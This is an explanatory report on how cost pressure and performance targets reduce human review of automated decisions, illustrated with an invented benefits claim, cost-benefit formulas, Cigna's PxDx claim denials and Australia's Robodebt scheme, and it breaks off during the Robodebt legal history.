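# How cost pressure and performance metrics reduce human oversight of automated decisions

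## Human review of automated decisions and the ways it is reduced

Human oversight of automated decisions means the arrangements by which people can detect, question, change or stop a decision that software makes or recommends. Public agencies use such software to award benefits and recover debts, insurers use it to settle claims, and online platforms use it to take down posts. These organisations usually say that a person checks the result. But checking takes staff time and slows a process that the organisation often automated to save time. Budgets, savings targets and the performance metrics managers use to judge work, such as cases closed per day, create pressure to reduce these checks. Some organisations drop the check, while others keep it in the procedure manual but take away the time, information or authority that the reviewer needs.

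### One claim, from data to correction

An invented case shows where a person can intervene in an automated decision. Ruth cleans offices part-time, and a benefits agency pays her £600 a month towards her rent. In January her employer moves payday from the first of the month to the last, so two wages reach her bank account in the same calendar month, although she earns no more than before.

1. The employer sends its payroll data to the agency, and Ruth's file now shows double earnings for January. A clerk who checks incoming data for oddities could query the second wage before any software uses it.
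2. The agency's software adds up the month's earnings, compares the sum with the income limit, and recommends stopping the benefit and reclaiming January's £600. The staff who configured it could have set it to hold every case in which earnings suddenly double.
3. The recommendation goes to a caseworker. She can open the payslips, notice the two paydays and reject the recommendation. Nobody after her can act before Ruth loses money.
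4. The caseworker approves, and the agency sends Ruth a notice. If the letter gives the reason, Ruth can spot the mistake herself and phone. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells the public in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* that organisations should explain why they decide in this way and how it will affect the person. They should also mention the right to ask for human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.
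5. Ruth appeals. A second official can look at the payslips and overturn the decision, provided that Ruth knew she could appeal and managed to do it while short of £600.
6. The agency repays her. Someone there can also ask how many other claimants had a payday move that month, and change the software. If nobody asks, the next claimant in Ruth's position gets the same letter.

People often speak of several of these events as one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Ruth's case, these correspond to the income figure, the proposal to stop the benefit, the caseworker's approval and the missing payment. A person can intervene between any two of them, but the timing matters a good deal. Ruth loses nothing if the error is corrected at step 3, while a correction at step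 5 may come after she has missed the rent.

### What counts as a review

The agency's software is an automated decision tool, meaning that it makes or recommends a decision about a person or case. Such a tool may be a machine-learning model or a fixed rule of the kind that caught Ruth. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, takes the same broad view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The ICO uses a narrower legal definition of automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under that definition, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made the decision itself, and the till merely applies it. The broad definition is more useful for thinking about oversight, because a badly written rule can stop Ruth's benefit as easily as a badly trained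 model can.

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's presence in the process does not by itself make oversight effective.

A reviewer checks a tool's output before or after it takes effect. Suppose Ruth's caseworker read one line on a screen and clicked "approve". The agency would record a completed review, with the caseworker's name and the time. This is a nominal review, which the organisation records as done although the reviewer could not or did not examine the case. In a substantive review, the reviewer has the time, information, competence, authority and incentive to reach a different result. *LAAF* (2026), a framework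 for accountability in applications of large language models, uses "ceremonial" and "substantive" for much the same distinction.

Under UK data protection law, a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated and is subject to extra restrictions and safeguards if it significantly affects the person. An organisation can't avoid these just by having someone click a button. The ICO wants the reviewer to assess the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. The review has to happen in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to the person and while the review can still affect the outcome.

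Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They name four conditions, and hold that oversight fails if any one of them is missing:

- Causal power: the reviewer can actually change something. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. A comment box that nobody reads would be another.
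- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose the right response. Ruth's caseworker needs the payslips, and she also needs to know that the software counts wages by calendar month.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the work. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
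- Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent the harm.

An outsider can learn little about the quality of a review from whether the reviewer changed the result. A caseworker who studies the file and agrees with the tool has done a substantive review, but in the record her approval looks the same as a careless one. She would have been more likely than a careless reviewer to catch an error if the tool had made one. A low override rate (the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers change) can therefore result from a good tool or from reviewers who have stopped checking.

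### Approval, monitoring and audit

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, or examine the system as a whole and change how it works. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from monitoring by whether the process produces a decision without the person. If it doesn't, the person is a "gate", which engineers usually call a human in the loop. If the decision goes ahead unless the person objects, the person is a "switch", or a human on the loop.

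The two designs can look almost identical in an office. Suppose Ruth's agency replaces the "approve" button with a 48-hour window in which she may object. She still sees the same files at the same desk. But when she is too busy to review a recommendation, it now takes effect after 48 hours, whereas before, the decision was delayed and the claimant kept their benefit in the meantime. Baum and Laux point out that a widely used scale of automation levels puts these designs only one step apart, at five and six. They consider the difference one of kind, and this example suggests that they are right.

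Audits work on a longer cycle: staff examine past decisions daily, weekly or yearly and use the findings to adjust the tool. This protects later claimants but doesn't help those whose cases were already decided, unless the agency reopens those decisions or holds each batch back until the audit is over. People can also control the tool in advance, for example by forbidding it to stop a benefit on the basis of one month's income. Baum and Laux count this as corrective control if staff can revisit the limit after seeing how the tool behaves. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines list "human-in-command" beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. The phrase usually refers to control over the whole system, including the choice not to use it.

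Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs several layers at once. In Ruth's agency, a caseworker would provide the real-time layer and an analyst the systemic layer. If the analyst noticed that stopped benefits jumped every time a large employer moved its payday, they could have the tool redesigned. A compliance officer would enforce the law and the agency's contracts. The layers depend on each other, because the analyst may learn of the payday problem only if caseworkers have a way to report it.

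Baum and Laux and the ICO seem to disagree about which arrangement protects people best because they are answering different questions. Baum and Laux ask whether oversight lowers the risk from the system, while the ICO asks whether a human took part in the decision about a particular person. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor, who need not handle every case, can offer more protection than a gatekeeper who approves everything. They also see a conflict of roles when the person whose approval keeps the process moving must also oversee it. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute for human involvement in individual decisions, since some decisions would then go unchecked. An agency could lower the risk from its system and still leave someone without rent money.

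### Four ways to reduce oversight

The most obvious way to reduce human review is to remove the reviewer. The tool's recommendation becomes the decision, the software sends the letter, and no person looks at the case unless there is an appeal. Unions, journalists and legislators can see this change and argue about it, because a post or a whole team disappears from the organisation chart.

An agency can also keep the reviewer and give her less time for each case. In twenty minutes, Ruth's caseworker can open the payslips and telephone the employer, but in two she can only read the tool's summary and check that the name matches. In a small set of workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under fifteen seconds an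 answer. They often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers wanted to learn what reviewers need from a screen and did not measure how many errors people miss at that speed, but fifteen seconds allows little more than a glance. In an agency, such a cut would show up in the number of cases per day or minutes per case.

A third method keeps each review as thorough as before but limits which cases reviewers see. The agency might send them only claims above £1,000 a month, or only those in which the tool gives its result a low confidence score. Ruth's claim is small and the arithmetic on her income involved no uncertainty, so neither rule would send her case to a caseworker. The remaining reviewers may do excellent work, and a visitor watching them might not notice the reduction, because it is in the routing rules, which few people outside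 the agency read.

The agency can also take away the reviewer's power to change the result. It may let her comment but allow only a manager to reverse a decision, or require a written justification when she disagrees but not when she agrees. It may send the letter the week before the review. The 48-hour window also limits her power, because the agency treats her silence as consent. Even if she has plenty of time and knows exactly what went wrong with Ruth's claim, Ruth can still lose the money. To detect this, an outsider would have to check the permissions in the case-management software and find out what happens to a caseworker who says no.

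An agency can easily combine three of these methods and still say truthfully that a trained staff member reviews its decisions.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a tool reports something that isn't there, and a false negative occurs when it misses something that is. Ruth's agency built its tool to find claimants whose income exceeds the limit, so its mistake about Ruth is a false positive. If the tool misses a claimant's undeclared earnings and the claimant keeps the benefit, that is a false negative. The labels depend on what the tool is built to find. If the agency had built it to find people who qualify, the mistake about Ruth would be a false negative.

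The mistake about Ruth harms her first, while the agency loses money when it overpays someone else. Staff can usually reduce one kind of error by moving a threshold, but this increases the other kind, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the tradeoff. If the tool ignored any excess that lasted only a month, it would avoid the mistake about Ruth but miss some people whose income really had gone over the limit.

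A low error rate can also hide a large number of mistakes. At 2 percent, a caseworker who decides a thousand claims a year makes twenty mistakes, while a tool that makes one million decisions makes 20,000. The tool's mistakes also tend to repeat, because a fixed rule that misreads a moved payday will do so every time.

How the 20,000 divide depends on how common the thing is that the tool looks for. Suppose that 10,000 of the million claimants are over the income limit and 990,000 are not, and that the tool errs 2 percent of the time with each group:

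| | Tool recommends stopping | Tool recommends paying |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit (10,000) | 9,800 | 200 |
| Within the limit (990,000) | 19,800 | 970,200 |

The tool is 98 percent accurate, but two-thirds of the 29,600 claimants whose benefits it recommends stopping are within the limit. A caseworker reviewing these recommendations would be right to reject two out of three.

In the same example, if the agency narrows review to recommendations to stop a benefit, caseworkers can catch any of the 19,800 false positives but none of the 200 false negatives. If it exempts "routine" stops from review, caseworkers won't see the cases of most people in Ruth's position.

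Not every decision necessarily needs a human check, since some tools make few errors and some errors are easy to undo. The main question is when a cut in review follows from evidence about the tool and when it follows from budgets and targets. If Ruth's agency cuts review from twenty minutes a case to two, its staff may first have re-examined a sample of stopped benefits in full and found that a longer review would have saved hardly any of them. Or the finance department may already have cut the posts from next year's budget, so that the remaining staff hours allow only two minutes a case. The motives can also mix, since an agency that is short of money has a strong reason to look for evidence that it can manage with less.

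## What a review costs and who pays when it is skipped

A manager who wants to know whether a review is worth its cost needs four numbers: the chance p that the tool has made an error, the chance d that the reviewer catches the error, the loss L if nobody does, and the cost c of the review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays for itself if

p × d × L > c.

Assume that twenty minutes of a caseworker's time costs Ruth's agency £8 and that a review of this length catches 80 percent of errors. Assume also that when Ruth doesn't receive her £600 and can't pay her rent, she loses another £300 through things such as a late fee, interest on a loan and a day's wages lost to phone calls. Only the £300 counts as a loss to society as a whole, because the agency still has the £600.

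The tool in the earlier example makes an error in 2 percent of all decisions, but 67 percent of its recommendations to stop a benefit are wrong. If caseworkers reviewed all million decisions, each review would prevent an average loss of £4.80 (0.02 × 0.8 × £300), less than the £8 it costs. Reviewing a recommendation to stop a benefit would prevent an average loss of about £160. On these figures, the agency should let routine payments through without review and check every recommendation to stop a benefit.

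The formula can mislead a manager who uses it to choose the length of a review. The manager has to compare the extra cost of a longer review with the extra loss it prevents. A two-minute glance costs 80p and, if it catches 10 percent of errors (another assumption), prevents a loss of £20 per recommended stop. That is twenty-five times its cost, a better return than the full twenty-minute review gives. But the other eighteen minutes cost only £7.20 and prevent a further £140 of loss, so cutting the review to two minutes is a bad decision.

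### An earlier model of supervision

*To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017) gives a similar rule for algorithms in general. An essay version on Robohub (2017) includes the same equations and uses the example of a company that matches adverts with online videos. The company earns a reward for each good match and pays a penalty for each bad one. The algorithm is worth using without supervision if the odds of a correct decision exceed the ratio of penalty to reward. At 98 percent accuracy the odds are 49 to 1, so the company profits if an error costs less than 49 times what a correct decision earns.

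Mateos-Garcia then adds a human supervisor. When she corrects an error, the company avoids the penalty and also earns the reward, so L in the formula above corresponds to the reward plus the penalty. Supervision pays if this sum, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the share of decisions she checks, exceeds her cost. (The essay's equation for the supervised case charges the penalty on errors she checked instead of those she missed, but the final rule is correct.)

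The model makes some strong assumptions. The supervisor corrects every error in the decisions she checks, which amounts to setting d at 1 for those cases. Mateos-Garcia acknowledges that real supervisors have biases and miss things, which makes them less worth hiring. He also assumes that as the company makes more decisions, the reward and penalty stay constant but accuracy falls, because the algorithm is applied to less typical cases and more people try to game it.

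Mateos-Garcia's model explains why managers look for savings in supervision in particular. One improvement by a data scientist applies to millions of decisions, whereas a supervisor checks them one at a time, so supervisors come to take up most of the labour bill as the company grows. A company that can't afford enough supervisors may also stop making the decisions. He gives the example of YouTube, which had begun to block adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views, where a good match between advert and video earned little and a bad one could be expensive.

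### Losses that fall on other people

The penalty in this model includes only the company's own losses. Mateos-Garcia notes that errors can also cause losses outside the organisation, and he gives this as a reason to keep people involved even when the penalty looks small. But a manager who maximises the organisation's own returns will ignore these externalised harms, which are losses that fall on people outside the organisation that made the wrong decision.

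Ruth bears the late fee, the interest and the lost wages. The agency bears a cost only if she appeals. If one in ten people in her position appeals, and each appeal costs the agency £100 to handle, a wrongly stopped benefit costs the agency £10 on average. Reviewing a recommended stop then saves the agency an average of 0.67 × 0.8 × £10, or about £5.40, but the review costs £8. The agency therefore loses more than £2 on a review that prevents £160 of loss to society as a whole.

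This can happen even when nobody in the agency is callous and the caseworkers care a great deal about Ruth. A good manager may insist on the review anyway, but the manager's budget includes the £8 for every review and leaves out Ruth's late fee, which appears only on her bank statement.

The calculation also leaves out the £600 that the agency keeps if Ruth never appeals. If the agency counts that money as a saving, an error can be worth more to it than a correct decision.

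### Cigna's list

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with former executives and doctors, several of whom spoke anonymously. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, disputes much of the account.

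In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse would typically screen the claim first, and then a doctor called a medical director would review it. Former executives said denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna paid for cheap blood tests because reviewing and denying the claims could cost more.

In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. His team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses, and Cigna called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. If the diagnosis on a claim didn't match the procedure, the software flagged the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. According to former employees, the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former employee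 said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That adds up to 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working 40-hour weeks for the two months. Muney said that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, which can make speed a target. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about forty hours at the average speed.

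ProPublica also obtained a 2014 presentation in which Cigna staff weighed whether to add a nerve test to the list. The test takes about an hour, costs a few hundred dollars and can help detect nerve damage from diabetes or an autoimmune disease. At the time, Cigna paid for every test without review. The staff estimated that listing it would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added the test, although the staff had also noted that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and could leave patients with higher costs.

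The saving comes to about $135 per denial. That is less than the price of the test, perhaps because Cigna expected to pay some of the claims after an appeal or a corrected submission. If a manual review costs $200, the low end of "a few hundred dollars", reviewing 17,800 claims by hand would have cost $3.56 million, and Cigna would have lost over a million dollars a year by denying them. The denials saved money only if each review cost less than $135, and a review that takes a doctor 1.2 seconds costs almost nothing.

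### What a wrong denial is worth

These figures do not show how many denials were wrong. Muney said the list was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. Insurers pass the cost of useless tests on in their premiums, so if the 17,800 nerve tests were useless, Cigna was right to stop paying for them.

But the insurer also saves money when a denial is wrong. Suppose it refuses a claim of value v that it should have paid. A share a of patients appeal, each appeal costs the insurer k, and a share r of the appeals succeed, after which the insurer pays the claim after all. Its average gain from the wrong denial is

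v × (1 − a × r) − a × k.

One of ProPublica's cases gives a value for v. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill in 2022 after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

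Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The table shows how much an insurer gains from wrongly denying a $350 claim at different appeal rates, assuming that 80 percent of appeals against wrong denials succeed and that each appeal costs the insurer $300. Only the $350 and the 5 percent come from the article.

| Share of patients who appeal | Insurer's average gain per wrong denial |
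|---|---|
| 5% | $321 |
| 25% | $205 |
| 50% | $60 |
| 75% | −$85 |
| 100% | −$230 |

The insurer makes money on wrong denials until about 60 percent of the affected patients appeal. These patients may well appeal at a higher rate than the 5 percent Cigna expected overall, but the rate would have to be twelve times as high to eliminate the profit. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in developing PxDx, described the reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

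Catching a wrong denial costs the insurer $321 on top of the reviewer's time, so L in the first formula is negative for the insurer. Even a free and perfect review would lose the insurer money, and it would lose more with a reviewer who is better at finding these errors.

The formula omits some reasons a real insurer has to hold back. Angry patients may complain to the employer that chose the plan, regulators may investigate, and a court may order the company to change its practice or return money. The formula also assumes that the insurer pays the claims. Cigna insures some people directly, but for many employers it only administers a plan that the employer funds, so the employer keeps the $350. Cigna may still benefit if low costs help it win the contract, but its gain would be smaller and harder to calculate.

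The patient doesn't always bear the loss. Under most of Cigna's contracts, a provider in its network isn't supposed to bill the patient for the unpaid amount, so the laboratory or doctor loses the money. Cigna still doesn't bear the loss, but the provider may be better able than the patient to dispute the decision.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis code. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", and said nobody is denied care because the review takes place after the patient has received the service.

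Cigna published a longer defence on its website in July 2023, which Becker's summarised in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Cigna said PxDx covered about 50 common, low-cost services. It said a physician individually reviewed claims without a correct code, in groups of no more than 50, and the provider could resubmit or appeal. According to Cigna, PxDx denials made up less than 1 percent of its total claims volume. The company said the technology was over ten years old, used no artificial intelligence or algorithms, and resembled tools used by other insurers and the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency. It also said that the savings benefited members and customers, and that its physicians had no incentive to deny claims. Cigna added that most patients faced no additional costs after a denial, and repeated this in a statement quoted in *California Judge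 gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

Cigna has gone further in court, where its lawyers call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate in their statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed. They say medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and can work quickly because the policies already contain the medical evidence. The lawyers add that denial letters give the specific reason and explain how to appeal, and that medical directors would overturn a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary. They also quote ProPublica's sentence that the system "simply allowed Cigna to cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". In the article, that sentence follows Muney's explanation of what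 the list was for and seems to summarise his view.

Some of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. A list can speed up approvals and also make claims easy to deny, and a limit of 50 claims at a time fits the former doctor's description of signing 50 in ten seconds. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, so it is an automated decision tool whether or not it is an algorithm.

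The claim that Cigna built the system to speed up payment is harder to reconcile with the nerve test. Cigna was already paying for that test in every case without review, so the list could do little to make approval easier. ProPublica reported that the Medicare and Medicaid system used as a comparison blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject any on medical grounds. How much of a claim the medical directors looked at remains in dispute, and the lawsuits may produce better evidence.

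### The lawsuits

Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, claiming unpaid benefits, a breach of Cigna's duty to run their plans in the members' interest, and violations of the state's unfair competition law. On 31 March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the other two claims, because a Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that PxDx played no part in their denials and they offered no evidence against this.

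The claim about the duty to members survived, as did part of the unfair competition claim. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His reasoning depends on the difference between nominal and substantive review, but he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did, because at this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a breach.

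In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The parties planned to question its remaining corporate representative in mid-October. They asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class on 29 October 2026. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027.

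A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it in March 2024 (Law360, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al*, 2023). The plaintiffs in the two cases now share documents and witnesses.

### Cheap execution and expensive checking

PxDx is a simple list, and newer software can do far more complicated work at low cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models what happens when the cost of automating a task falls quickly but the cost of verifying the result does not. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The paper calls the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

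They sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. Firms can safely automate tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. They use this to explain the early success of chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose output a user can judge in seconds. The danger is in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys an agent on such a task without checking its work keeps the gain, while other people bear much of the risk. The agent's output may score well on everything the firm measures and still fail to do what people wanted.

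Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of capable reviewers may shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and firms are automating the junior jobs that involve it. Senior staff are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Firms may try to save money by having one AI system check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both systems can miss the same errors.

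The argument depends on verification staying expensive, and in some tasks it may not. Ruth's agency could give its caseworkers a screen that shows the dates of a claimant's last six wages, which might cut a check from twenty minutes to one. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in tools that make systems easier to observe. They predict that without such investment, the cost of checking will fall too slowly to keep up. PxDx is an old list of rules and not an autonomous agent, so it can't confirm this prediction, but it illustrates the private incentive they describe.

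Cigna's history also shows that expensive checking can protect people. Before PxDx, a doctor's review cost more than many small claims were worth, so Cigna paid them. If ProPublica's account is right, batch sign-off removed that protection by making it cheaper to record a review, but not to carry out a substantive one. The effect of a review being too expensive therefore depends on what happens when nobody does it. Cigna used to pay the patient's bill, but at Ruth's agency, which has a 48-hour window for objections, the claimant loses her rent money.

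## Savings promised in advance: budgets, short horizons and Robodebt

The cost formula compares what a review costs with the loss it prevents, but it doesn't account for when each occurs. An agency that cuts review saves on salaries in the first month. The cost of its errors comes later, because claimants first have to notice them, then appeal and sometimes sue. If senior staff judge the cut before then, they mainly see the savings.

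### A cut that looks good for two years

Suppose Ruth's agency saves £10,000 a month from the day it cuts human review, and nothing else changes for eighteen months. From month 19, refunds, appeals and legal fees for wrongly stopped benefits cost it £15,000 a month.

| Month | Savings so far | Cost of errors so far | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | £180,000 | £0 | +£180,000 |
| 24 | £240,000 | £90,000 | +£150,000 |
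| 54 | £540,000 | £540,000 | £0 |
| 60 | £600,000 | £630,000 | −£30,000 |

A manager whose appraisal falls in month 24 can report a success, even though the balance has been falling by £5,000 a month for half a year. By month 60 she may have moved to a better job elsewhere, leaving her successor to cover the shortfall.

It is reasonable to give later costs less weight, because money saved today can earn interest. At 6 percent a year, the loss over five years shrinks to about £1,000 in today's money. But the agency keeps losing money every month after that, so a longer horizon still counts against the cut. The manager's appraisal is much cruder than an interest rate, because it gives no weight to anything after month 24. The table includes only the agency's own costs, so Ruth's late fee is left out at every horizon.

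### Research on managerial short-termism

Economists have studied this problem mostly in companies with shareholders. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Jeremy Stein modelled a manager who cares about the current share price and can raise this year's profit at the cost of a larger loss later. Investors see the profit but not how the manager achieved it. Suppose they assume that every company has brought forward £5 million of profit from future years. A company that reports £100 million without doing this then looks as if it earned only £95 million, so its manager has a reason to bring forward £5 million too. In equilibrium investors correctly allow for this, but the companies still bear the later losses.

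For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed about twenty more in depth. About 80 percent said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project for the same purpose, even if it meant a small loss in value. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents chose to take part, so the answers are better evidence of what executives consider acceptable than of how much value companies lose.

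Later studies of actual investment disagree. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found from tax returns that listed companies invested more than private ones, especially in research. Steven Kaplan (2018) objected that critics had been warning about short-termism for decades, while American corporate profits stayed high. He argued that the damage should have appeared by then if companies had been sacrificing their future.

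None of this research measured human review. Public agencies also have no share price, though they do have annual budgets and ministers who change jobs. The research makes it plausible that a manager would cut review to meet a target, but a documented case is better evidence.

### Twenty thousand investigations a year

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this happened. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview. (All sums in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.)

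The government had compared welfare records with tax records since 1991. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer investigated. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes this work in detail. They were on the staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. The officer first asked the person for payslips. If these didn't settle the matter, she would generally use her legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. She needed earnings for each fortnight, because the law requires benefits to be calculated by the fortnight, and she typed them into a debt calculator by hand.

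The department allowed her to spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the period only if she had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures. It acknowledged in its guidelines that the resulting debt could be too high or too low.

The comparison produced hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, but the department had the staff to investigate about 20,000 a year. It chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

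### The 2015 budget measure

Tony Abbott's government won office in 2013 after a campaign that prioritised budget control and debt reduction. In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In February, officials at the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, sent him a proposal to collect more overpayments. The government included it in the May budget as part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

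The proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to investigate them. DHS planned to do almost everything online. The Royal Commission found that the forecast savings depended on reducing human involvement, and preferably eliminating it. Once the forecast was in the budget, DHS could not bring back the old enquiries without giving up much of the savings.

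The forecast was also weak because officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant large debts to collect. A discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment, and officers had already investigated the 20,000 most promising files from each year. Those files had probably yielded most of the money. The government still extended the scheme to further years, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the planned savings at $4.7 billion.

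### From an officer's enquiry to a letter

Under Robodebt, the software compared the records and sent the person a letter about any discrepancy, which she had to explain online. If she didn't reply, or her reply didn't resolve it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt. It could also add a 10 percent penalty. DHS no longer had to find out what she had earned, so it was up to her to prove that its figure was wrong.

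This was often difficult. The scheme went back about five years, while the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Former recipients had moved house and never received the letter. DHS also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The software also averaged the income of some people who did reply. They had confirmed that the annual figure was correct, as it often was, and nobody had warned them that it would then be averaged.

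DHS had reason to expect trouble, because only about 40 percent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating those pilots. The last stage of its limited release had involved about 1,000 people, but DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the investigations it used to carry out in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the system.

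AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this online phase. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission also concluded that removing "the human element" was "a key factor in the harm" the scheme did. But having staff handle the cases would not have prevented false debts unless they were also allowed to look for people's real earnings. In a manual version that DHS had run in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied.

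### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports this correctly. If her employer gives the whole year as the period of work, the software divides $26,000 by 26.

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
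| Last 13 fortnights, on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |

Both columns add up to $26,000, but the software has her earning $13,000 while she was on benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Earnings of $1,000 would cut it by $450, so the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850. With the penalty, the demand comes to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Understating her earnings in the first half of the year doesn't offset overstating them in the second, because she received no benefit in the first half.

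Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same earnings every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to report the financial year. People who need benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have uneven earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

### The legal warnings

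Officials knew about this problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The February 2015 proposal to Morrison mentioned that legislation would be needed. By 3 March, officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that left out averaging, said no legislation was needed and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

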